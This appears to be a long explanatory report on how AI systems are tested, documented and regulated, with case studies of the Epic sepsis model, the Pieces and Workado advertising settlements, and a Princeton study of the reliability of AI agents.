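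The British system is better on this point in principle, because UKAS assesses impartiality as well as competence. But UKAS's AI work has so far centred on management systems, not products. In November 2025 it accredited the standards body BSI to certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001. BSI (2025) contrasted this with a possible "wild west" of unchecked providers, a description that favours BSI's own services.

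Singapore was right to proceed without a complete set of standards, because accredited firms will help to show which standards are needed. Its scheme would be stronger if it also tested how well those firms find faults. Medical laboratories already analyse samples whose contents the test organisers know, and the foundation could similarly give firms an application containing, say, 40 planted faults. If one firm found 35 and another found 12, buyers would learn more from those results than from either firm's certificate. The foundation could also require that, whenever a client uses an accredited firm's results in public, the firm disclose who chose the scope, how many cases it ran and what it could not examine.

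## The Epic sepsis model and the documentation of medical AI

Changi General Hospital had an outside firm test its report summaries before relying on them without human checks. Hundreds of American hospitals used an alarm for sepsis without first getting such a test. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and about one in three people who die in hospital have it. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often find sepsis hard to recognise while it is developing.

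In 2018 Epic Systems released a sepsis model. More than half of American hospitals used the company's records software. The model reads a patient's electronic record about every 15 minutes, produces a score from 0 to 100, and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. Epic built it from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health organisations. The model was appealing because older alarms used cruder rules, and a doctor at Saint Louis University Hospital told Aquino, a writer for a pathology magazine, that the previous alarm "fired all the time".

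By 2021 the model had 170 customers, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Evidence of its performance came largely from Epic's own information sheet. In June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a large independent test.

### What the Michigan researchers found

The researchers examined 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a patient as septic if the case met the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or had a sepsis diagnosis code together with two signs of inflammation and one sign of organ failure within six hours. By this definition, sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays. The researchers counted only the model's scores from before the onset of sepsis.

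The researchers used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well the model separated patients who developed sepsis from those who didn't. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its information sheet, and the researchers found 0.63.

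Both figures could be correct. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic also dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, when they recognised it, although a hospital buys an alarm mainly for the cases its clinicians would otherwise miss.

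An AUC covers every possible threshold, while a nurse works with only one. Michigan's was 6, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. The study's totals give the following results:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity, called recall in the hiring example, is the share of septic patients for whom the alarm sounds. Here it was 843 of 2,552, or 33%.

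Across the hospital, staff would have seen about 22 newly flagged patients a day. Fewer than three of them had sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one case. About five other patients a day developed sepsis without a prior alert. An alert raised a patient's chance of sepsis from 6.6% to 12%, while the absence of an alert lowered it only to 5.4%, too little for a nurse to safely take as reassurance.

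The alarm was most useful where clinicians were slow to act. It flagged 183 septic patients who did not receive antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 patients flagged. If each check took ten minutes, staff would have spent more than six hours checking alerts to find each of these patients. A hospital might reasonably spend that time to prevent a death, but only if its staff still took the alerts seriously after 37 that hadn't helped.

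Epic disputed the findings. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that the researchers chose a low threshold, skipped the tuning that hospitals do before using the model, and overlooked the value of finding those 183 patients. The last point is fair. The complaint about the threshold is weak, because the model already missed two-thirds of the cases and a higher threshold would have missed more. The AUC of 0.63 also doesn't depend on the threshold.

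### Later tests and the second version

The Michigan result did not show how much the model had learned from clinicians. The model's inputs included antibiotic orders, which doctors place when they already suspect an infection. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined 77,582 stays at the same hospital and removed the later scores in stages.

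| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before staff ordered any test or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of these stays, so an alert before the staff had acted gave them almost no information. Some of the decline in the model's score may reflect how little data a record contains early in a stay. But the model scored 0.87 with hindsight and 0.47 before the staff had acted, so its predictions mostly reflected what the doctors were already doing.

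Results elsewhere varied. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that, at two county emergency departments in Texas, the median alert in a sepsis case came at onset, giving no warning time. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. One hospital reported that, after it introduced the model, the death rate among high-scoring patients who had not yet received suitable antibiotics fell from 24.3% to 15.9%. That comparison had no control group, so other improvements in care could explain some or all of the change.

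Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, defines sepsis by clinical criteria instead of billing codes, and is trained on each hospital's own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same health systems. With each hospital's threshold set to catch 60% of cases, staff would have to check four to eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. With the first version, they would have had to check seven to 14.

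This is a real improvement, but it excludes many sepsis cases. The model cannot reliably score patients in their first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who became septic in that hour and had no count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed lowers sensitivity there from 60% to 42%. Staff may well have spotted many of them without the model, since they were already very ill on arrival.

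The model's measured performance also depends on how researchers count. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint of June 2026, reports an AUC of 0.86 for the second version when each patient counts once, and 0.62 when each score counts separately. The higher figure typically uses the highest score from a patient's whole stay, which nobody knows until the stay is over, whereas a nurse has to decide using the current score. Dutta, McMurry and Tasi found that the second version's discrimination, precision and warning time also varied considerably with the definition of sepsis.

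### What a document could have told the hospital

Two proposals from AI researchers have shaped most thinking about documentation. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues suggested that every dataset should have a datasheet, like those supplied with electronic components. It would describe the dataset's purpose, contents, suitable uses, and methods of collection and labelling, and name whoever maintains it. The following year Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and colleagues proposed model cards for trained models. A card covers the model's intended and unsuitable uses, its limits, its training and test data, and its test results, including separate results for different groups of people.

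A good datasheet for Epic's training data would have disclosed that the sepsis labels came from billing codes. A good model card would have listed antibiotic orders among the inputs and stated when the time window for each prediction began. A capable hospital statistician could have seen the problem from those facts, but most readers would probably have looked only at the reported AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

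American rules later required much of this information. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a federal agency, certifies records software. From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool had to give its users 31 "source attributes", as Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes. They covered:

- who developed the tool and who paid for it
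- its output, intended use, intended patients, and known risks and limits
- the data behind it, including any use of demographic or social information
- how the developer had validated it and how well it performed
- how the developer would monitor and maintain it

The software had to give users access to a plain-language version of this information, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). EU technical documentation, by contrast, goes mainly to authorities. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks, but the rule set no minimum performance. It left users to judge whether a tool was valid and safe, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A developer that had no results from outside data could mark them as unavailable.

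In a February 2026 letter, California's attorney general compared the attributes to a nutrition label. Food companies measure calories in the same way, but the attributes required no common method of measurement, so two developers could define sepsis differently and report AUCs that no buyer could compare. Epic could have published its original figures without breaking the rule.

### The end of the federal requirement

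At the end of 2025 ONC proposed to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria and revise seven more. One revision would "fully remove" what ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* called the AI "model card" requirements. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

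The final rule, published on 28 October 2026, was milder overall, removing 14 criteria instead of the proposed 34 (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). But it kept the proposed AI changes, which ended both the source attributes and the duty to manage risk. Under ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), most changes take effect on 27 December, 60 days after publication, and a few on 1 January 2027. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) gives the expected savings for the whole rule, so the figure is of little use for estimating the cost of the attributes alone.

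ONC's argument about utility deserves an answer, because documentation can't protect patients if nobody reads it. But ONC proposed to end the requirement less than a year after it took effect, which was hardly enough time to learn whether the documentation was useful.

### Are the documents complete, and does anyone use them?

Studies have found that model documentation is often incomplete. In 2022 Jonathan Lu and colleagues at Stanford compared Epic's documents for 12 of its models with 15 published reporting guidelines. The typical document covered about 40% of the items that applied to it. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues looked beyond medicine, analysing about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Developers filled in the section on training far more often than the sections on limitations and evaluation, which a buyer needs more.

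There is less evidence about how hospitals use this documentation. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, from a guide to governing AI in hospitals, lists the source attributes as required when a hospital considers a clinical tool. It also says the rule led several large academic medical centres to adopt model cards. This shows that some hospitals collected the documents, but not that any turned down a tool because of them.

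Saint Louis University Hospital used predicted performance figures to choose a threshold for Epic's alarm, then gathered its own data to see whether the predictions held, according to CAP Today. Staff responded to only 50% to 60% of alerts within 30 minutes, which the hospital could not have learned in advance from any vendor's document. In a national survey that Paige Nong and colleagues published in 2025, only 61% of hospitals with predictive models had checked the models' accuracy on local data.

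With the federal requirement gone, a hospital can still demand the same information in its contract. Large hospital groups have the bargaining power to do this, but a small rural hospital that depends on one records vendor probably doesn't.

### Planned changes under FDA rules

Documents also go out of date, and they may not apply to every hospital. The second Epic model is trained separately at each hospital, and the threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A card that recommended one threshold would mislead most of its readers.

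The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, normally requires a manufacturer to get fresh authorisation for a significant change to a device. A 2022 law lets the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device, and the agency finalised its guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024. In the plan, the manufacturer must describe the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what risks they bring. It can then make those changes without further authorisation if it follows the plan. Any other significant change still needs a new application.

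For a sepsis alarm, the plan might allow retraining on a hospital's last two years of records. It could require each retrained version to reach an AUC of 0.80 and detect 60% of cases on records not used in training. If the new version failed, the old one would stay in use. This would be much stronger than disclosure, because the manufacturer would have to set the pass mark before seeing the results.

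The plans' weakness is that they apply only to software that the FDA reviews as a device, and American law exempts some decision support whose reasoning clinicians can check for themselves. Epic's first sepsis model reached hospitals without FDA review. The agency's 2022 guidance indicated that software predicting urgent conditions such as sepsis does not qualify for the exemption, but by then the model had been in use for years.

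### Would a Validity Case have caught the problem?

The duty that Mukundan and colleagues would place on institutions, to justify the claims they draw from AI outputs, takes the form of a document called a "Validity Case". An assessor examines it and decides how far the institution may rely on each claim. The provider supplies evidence of what the tool can do, and the institution that uses it must show that the evidence applies locally. Their seven questions, put to a hospital that was considering Epic's first model, might have produced these answers:

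| Question | Answer for the sepsis model |
|---|---|
| What claim will support the decision? | The alarm finds sepsis early enough to change treatment |
| Do the data support that meaning? | Doubtful, because the labels came from billing codes |
| What could undermine the inference? | Antibiotic orders among the inputs |
| Why does the evidence apply here? | Unclear, because the data came from three other organisations |
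| What reliance is justified? | A silent trial, with no alerts to staff |
| Who must answer a challenge? | The hospital for its threshold, Epic for its evidence |
| When must reliance change? | After a new version or a change in the mix of patients |

If the assessor finds that the claim is clear but the evidence is insufficient, the institution must gather more evidence, narrow the use or postpone it. If the assessor finds that evidence contradicts the claim, the institution must suspend its reliance and reconsider past decisions.

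Epic's model would have fallen under the finding of thin evidence, and a silent trial could easily have remedied that. Michigan had about eight sepsis cases a day, so the trial would have collected 100 in two weeks. If the model had caught 33 of them, the hospital would have known with 95% confidence that sensitivity was between about 25% and 43%. A hospital with one case every two days would need almost seven months, and someone would have to review the records to confirm each diagnosis, but that is still a small effort for an alarm that would run around the clock for years.

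This test benefits from hindsight. An assessor in 2018 who accepted Epic's definition of sepsis would have found an AUC close to Epic's own and approved the alarm. The question about what could undermine the inference helps only if the assessor knows enough medicine to see why an antibiotic order is a suspicious input. Mukundan and colleagues acknowledge that a completed template provides no assurance by itself and that their proposal has not yet been tested in practice.

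The remedies also fit the case imperfectly, because a hospital cannot treat last year's sepsis the way an employer can reconsider a rejected applicant. Suspension would have mattered more. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 health organisations were still using the first version, according to Wong and colleagues. Some may have had good reason to keep it, since its AUC reached 0.84 at one of the four health systems in their study. A Validity Case would have required each organisation to show that the model worked well at its own sites.

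## Pieces Technologies and Workado: advertised accuracy as a legal claim

A company that advertises an accuracy figure in the United States must be able to support it, even if no AI law applies to its product. General consumer law forbids deceptive advertising, and enforcers have used it against AI companies. In 2024 the Texas Attorney General settled with Pieces Technologies, which sells software that summarises patient records. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, settled with Workado, which sold a detector of AI-written text.

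The FTC relies on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. A performance claim can violate Section 5 if it is false or if the company lacked adequate evidence when it made the claim. For example, a vendor that advertises a hiring tool as 90% accurate without testing it has broken the law, even if later tests show 90% accuracy. The FTC can therefore bring a case without measuring the product's accuracy.

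### What Pieces claimed and what Texas alleged

Pieces, a Dallas company, drafts summaries and clinical notes inside a hospital's records software. It had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Pieces advertised on its website that its rate of "critical" hallucinations (false or misleading output from a generative model) was below 0.001% and its rate of "severe" hallucinations was below 1 in 100,000, according to Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG's Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024).

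Pieces had devised these metrics itself. The two limits are the same number written in two ways, so a buyer would need to know how a critical hallucination differs from a severe one. The Texas Attorney General's press release of September 2024 defines neither term. It also does not specify the unit for the 100,000. If the unit is a summary, 5.4 million summaries could contain up to 54 severe errors. If the unit is a statement, and each summary contains 20, the limit is one faulty summary in 5,000, or about 1,080 in total.

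The Attorney General alleged that the metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending Pieces their patients' data in real time. The announcement includes no error rate from the state's investigation, so outsiders cannot tell whether the advertised figure was wrong, or by how much.

Pieces denied wrongdoing. It told HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately and that the Attorney General's press release misrepresented the agreement. It also said that the industry lacked a system for classifying hallucinations by risk, and that Pieces was trying to develop one. This last point was reasonable, and researchers have since proposed such systems. For example, *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues,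 2025) includes a classification of errors in medical summaries. Still, a company that invents its own categories has more reason to explain them in its advertisements.

The settlement mostly requires Pieces to explain its claims. If Pieces advertises a metric, it must disclose what the metric means and how it calculated the result. It must not make unsubstantiated claims about accuracy or reliability, and it must warn customers of harmful uses it knows of or could reasonably know of. These duties run through 2029 (Rangel, 2024, *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*). Pieces paid no penalty, although Texas law allows up to $10,000 per violation, according to the National Law Review.

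### What a rate of 1 in 100,000 would take to prove

By the 3/n rule, Pieces would need about 300,000 checked summaries without a severe error to support its claim with 95% confidence. One severe error would raise the number to about 474,000. Pieces had produced more than enough summaries for such a test, but only checked ones count. If a doctor needs five minutes to compare a summary with the patient's record, checking 300,000 would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work.

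Counting complaints would be much cheaper but unreliable. Suppose hospitals had reported 18 severe errors in 5.4 million summaries, or one in 300,000. If staff had noticed and reported only a tenth of the severe errors, the true rate would be one in 30,000, more than three times the advertised limit.

A better shortcut is to have software screen every summary and send the suspicious ones to doctors. If it flags 2% of 333,000 summaries, the doctors' work falls to about 550 hours. The company would also have to test the screening software, for example by planting severe errors. If the software catches all of 29 planted errors, the company can be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of errors like them. The extra 33,000 summaries allow for the errors it misses. Combining two uncertain results leaves somewhat less than 95% confidence overall, so a careful company would screen more summaries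 and plant more errors. The main weakness of this method is that the planted errors may not resemble real ones.

The company could also advertise a lower accuracy. To support a claim of fewer than one severe error in 1,000 summaries, it would need to check only 3,000 summaries and find no severe errors, which would take one doctor about six weeks. Hospitals could rely on that figure, though they might find it less impressive.

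### A detector that learned from research abstracts

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, advertised its AI Content Detector as 98% accurate, and in places as 98.3%, from November 2022 to June 2024. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the company aimed the tool mainly at marketers, students and other writers, and for about a year it sold unlimited use for $49 a month. Workado said on its website that the detector was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia and essays.

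Students in Norway, not Workado, had built and trained the model for an undergraduate thesis and released it free online. They trained it on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The FTC alleged that Workado took its 98.3% figure from the students' tests on academic text. On non-academic text, the best accuracy the students measured was 74.5%, and the model recognised AI-written text only 53.2% of the time. The students had published these results too, so Workado could have learned from the documentation that the model was less accurate on non-academic text, but it advertised only the figure for academic text.

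The training data explains the gap. A detector learns whatever separates the human examples from the ChatGPT examples it is trained on. Research abstracts are short and formal and follow a pattern, so ChatGPT's versions probably differ from human ones in a few consistent ways. A sales page written by ChatGPT may show none of those differences, in which case the detector will tend to class it as human. Workado also promoted the tool for text from GPT-4, Claude and Bard, none of which the students had used in training.

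The students had kept their test data separate from their training data, as good practice requires. This stops a model from scoring well by memorising examples, but it doesn't show how the model would handle a blog post. The high score was probably sound for abstracts but lacked external validity for other kinds of text.

### Was it no better than a coin toss?

When the FTC announced the case, the head of its consumer protection bureau said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". This comparison mistakes the detector's recall for AI-written text, 53.2%, for its accuracy. Suppose the students had tested 500 texts by people and 500 by AI. If the 74.5% and the 53.2% came from the same test, the detector caught 266 of the AI texts and correctly passed 479 of the human ones, getting 745 of the 1,000 right. Coin tosses would get about 500 right and would wrongly flag about 250 of the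 human texts as AI-written, compared with 21 for the detector.

The comparison in the complaint is more precise. It applies to a marketer who submits only AI-written copy and wants to know whether a detector would flag it. The relevant figure for that customer is 53.2%.

The same detector's accuracy also changes with the mix of texts. If only 100 of 1,000 student essays came from AI, it would be right about 915 of them, or 91.5%. It would flag about 91 essays as AI-written, but honest students would have written 38 of those. A teacher who saw only the 91.5% figure would trust an accusation far too much. No mix would bring this detector up to 98%, because even on human text it is right only about 96% of the time.

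### Competent and reliable evidence

The FTC's *Decision and Order* of August 2025 bars Workado from claiming that a detector works unless the company has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes each claim. Qualified people must have conducted and evaluated the tests behind that evidence objectively, using methods that their profession generally accepts as accurate. The evidence must be good, extensive and recent enough to show that the claim is true, and Workado must weigh it against any relevant contrary evidence. Workado neither admitted nor denied the FTC's allegations.

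The order doesn't specify a minimum accuracy or a number of test cases. Workado could lawfully advertise a detector that catches 60% of AI-written text if it could prove that figure. *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes standards for this kind of evidence as still developing.

The list of records that Workado must keep is more specific. It includes the reasons for choosing each metric, the sources of the test data and the share of each kind of text in it, any steps taken to keep training and test data apart, and why the test data suits the product's expected uses. Workado could not honestly have claimed that research abstracts suited those uses.

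EPIC (2025), a privacy group unrelated to the hospital software company Epic, wanted Workado to submit its detector to independent testing before making any claim. The FTC declined, saying that evidence may include independent tests and that the order was already adequate. Independent testing would have helped less than EPIC supposed. The Norwegian students were already independent of Workado and their results were public, but Workado used a result for one kind of text to sell the product for another. It could have done the same with a new independent test.

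The FTC's approach to publication was less convincing. *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) described a duty to post a statement of the supporting evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order contains no such duty, although one of its definitions still refers to a provision on a "public statement". Customers therefore depend on the FTC to inspect evidence that they could have judged for themselves.

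### What an honest accuracy statement contains

The two settlements suggest that an honest accuracy claim needs to state a metric, a test set, the conditions of use, the uncertainty and a date. The example below uses the invented test of 1,000 texts.

| Element | Workado's advertisement | A fuller statement |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | "98% accuracy" | Recognised 53% of AI-written texts and 96% of human ones |
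| Test set | Not stated | 500 marketing texts by people and 500 by ChatGPT, none used in training |
| Conditions | Text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard | Unedited English text; not tested on other AI models |
| Uncertainty | Not stated | 95% intervals of 49% to 58% and 94% to 97% |
| Date | "now" | Version 2, tested in March 2024 |

Even critics of inflated accuracy claims get the metric wrong, so naming it correctly matters. The Electronic Privacy Information Center told the FTC that Epic Systems' sepsis model was marketed as 76% to 83% accurate but was closer to 63%. Those figures are areas under the ROC curve, not the percentage of patients classified correctly.

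The test date matters especially for a detector, because a test on text from 2023 is weak evidence of how well it detects text from models released in 2026. Readers may skip these details in an advertisement, so they could go on a linked page. Workado's banner had room for "98% accurate on research abstracts", which would have removed the worst of the deception, although few marketers would have bought the product on that claim.

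### Late enforcement and the reward for silence

Advertising law is usually enforced after customers have paid. Workado's 98% claim ran for about 19 months, and the final order came 14 months after the claim ended. The order required Workado to email subscribers about the settlement, but not to refund them. A hospital that had relied on a false error rate would face a worse problem, because a later correction would not help a patient whose doctor had already acted on a wrong summary.

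The law also covers only what a company claims, including what it implies. It therefore still applies to a firm that sells an "AI detector" that detects nothing, even if the firm advertises no accuracy figure. But a vague promise is much harder to disprove than a number. If one vendor truthfully advertises 75% accuracy and its rival publishes no figure, the first vendor must keep evidence for its claim and may also lose customers. Pieces can avoid having to explain its metrics if it stops advertising them.

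American advertising law mostly lets sellers choose whether to publish accuracy figures, while the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to declare their systems' accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. If a large buyer demands figures before signing a contract, the law against deceptive claims helps the buyer, because a vendor that invents them takes a legal risk.

### Enforcement policy in 2026

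The FTC has continued to bring cases about AI marketing. In August 2026 it finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 to settle charges that they deceived customers about an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening" (FTC, 2026).

On 1 July, the FTC proposed a policy statement that would extend the idea of deception much further. Companies that "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with state AI laws, such as Colorado's, would risk deceiving consumers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. Fentonmiller (2026), in *Keith Fentonmiller's Techdirt Profile*, summarises the theory that consumers expect the most accurate answers possible because companies market their models as helpful, and that undisclosed steering defeats this expectation. The public could comment until 31 July.

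Fentonmiller objects that the proposal does not identify a single false advertisement or deceived consumer. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, argue that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. The proposal does have one attraction. A company that secretly made its product less accurate could no longer protect itself by not publishing an accuracy figure.

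But the FTC could compare Workado's 98% with a test result, whereas a general promise to be helpful has no metric or test set. Suppose a vendor adjusts its hiring tool to stop marking down applicants with employment gaps, to comply with a state anti-discrimination law. The tool becomes less accurate when judged against the decisions of past recruiters who disliked such gaps, but it may become more accurate when judged against how well people later did the job. The FTC would have to choose between those reference answers before it could accuse the vendor of suppressing accuracy.

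## The Princeton study of AI agent reliability

Even if Workado had tested its detector on the right kind of text and published the full result, a buyer would not have known whether the product would give the same answer twice. Repeatability matters more for AI agents, because an agent may act, for example by issuing a refund, before anyone checks its decision. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose twelve measurements to report alongside accuracy. According to AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, the Princeton University team released a preprint covering 14 models in February 2026. The final version covers 15 and corrects one formula.

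### Two agents with the same average

Suppose an airline tests two agents on refund requests, and both are 90% accurate. Agent A has a 90% chance of handling any request correctly on each attempt. Agent B handles the same 90% of requests correctly every time and always gets the other 10% wrong.

The airline picks a request at random and gives it to each agent eight times. Agent A has a 43% chance (0.9^8) of getting all eight right. Agent B has a 90% chance, because its result depends only on whether it can handle the request.

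These figures are values of pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed. Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced the measure in 2024 with τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. An older measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which suits programming because tests can identify a working attempt. With eight attempts, Agent A is almost certain to succeed at least once, while Agent B stays at 90%, so the two measures rank the agents in opposite orders.

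To estimate pass^k, a tester runs a task n times, counts c successes, and calculates

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If an agent succeeds in five runs out of six, only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four runs contain no failure, so pass^4 is 33%. For the same six runs pass@4 is 100%, since any four of them include a success.

Agent B is easier to manage, because staff can learn which requests it gets wrong and handle those themselves. But customers with those requests will never get the right answer by trying again, and they might all be, for example, wheelchair users. Agent A would correct nine in ten of its mistakes on a second attempt, if somebody noticed them.

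### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

Rabanser and colleagues took their four dimensions from practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Its main component, outcome consistency, is

C = (1/T) × Σ (2p − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks and p is the share of successful runs on each one. A task scores 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if half succeed. Agent A scores (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64 and Agent B scores 1.0. The other components compare the agent's steps, their order, and the time and money it uses.

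An agent that fails every task also scores 1.0, so the score means little without the accuracy. A model's consistency score can fall as the model improves, for example from 0.64 to 0 if its success rate on every task rises from 10% to 50%. This may partly explain why smaller models in the study were often as consistent as larger ones, although the paper suggests that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task.

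The score also depends on the number of runs. With five runs per task, Agent A would score about 0.71 on average instead of 0.64, because it would succeed on all five runs for 59% of tasks and look perfectly consistent on them. The preprint's formula made scores too low. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the formula gave 0 to every task on which the runs disagreed at all, until four readers pointed out the mistake.

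Robustness is a ratio, capped at 1:

R = accuracy under changed conditions / normal accuracy

The study calculates this score separately for faults in the agent's tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions. An agent whose success rate falls from 90% to 81% scores 0.9, as does one whose success rate falls from 10% to 9%.

Predictability concerns the agent's stated confidence, which the researchers asked for after each task. They sorted the answers into bands by confidence and calculated

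calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |success rate in band b − average confidence in band b|

where n_b is the number of answers in a band and N is the total. The calibration score is 1 minus this error. The Brier score, in the form used here, is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

If both agents state 90% confidence on every request, their calibration error is zero and their Brier score is 0.91, but their stated confidence doesn't help the airline decide which refunds to check. If Agent B instead stated 100% for the requests it gets right and 0% for the rest, its Brier score would be 1.0. The study also reports discrimination, which is the probability that a random success has a higher stated confidence than a random failure. This is the AUC from the sepsis research, applied to confidence.

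Safety covers how often an agent breaks a rule and how much harm results:

S = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

The overall reliability score is the simple average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because averaging would hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would look excellent, so they treat safety as a separate hard limit.

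That is the right decision, but the safety score has the same weakness. An agent that commits a violation of the highest severity (1.0) in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a minor violation (0.25) in 4% of tasks. Anyone choosing between them needs the frequency and severity separately, and the study reports both.

### Results for 15 models

The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between March 2024 and May 2026. They attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing and file handling, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The researchers ran each task five times. They then repeated the tasks with five reworded versions of each instruction, with altered data formats, and with a 20% chance of a fault on each tool call.

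Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives the results for one of the newest models in the study:

| | GAIA | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.8% | 79.5% |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Predictability | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Overall reliability | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Safety (not in the overall score) | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Consistency was GPT-5.5's weakest score on GAIA, and outcome consistency was modest for most models. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Calibration improved in recent models, though most remained badly overconfident on τ-bench, where their stated confidence identified failures little better than chance. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common safety violation.

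Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of progress in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Averaged over both benchmarks, the 15 agents' accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, but their reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

The comparison exaggerates the difference, because part of the reliability score was close to its maximum even for weak models. The most reliable agent is less than half as far from a perfect score as the least reliable one. The six most reliable agents are also the six most accurate. The conclusion is stronger for GAIA alone. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists an agent with 26% accuracy and another with 76%, both with a reliability of 0.82. The researchers also found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

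The high scores for coping with faults are also less impressive than they look. According to the paper's pseudocode, the test software itself retries a faulty call up to three times, and the retries have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. All three fail 10.5% of the time, so the agent sees an error on about 2% of calls instead of 20%. An agent that makes 20 calls has about a 35% chance of seeing at least one error.

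### Newer models

The tracker does not yet include any of the models that lead in December 2026, but other tests do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, such as asking how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants. A model passes a family only if it answers all four variants correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers.

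| Model | Success on a single try | All 16 correct | Expected if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |

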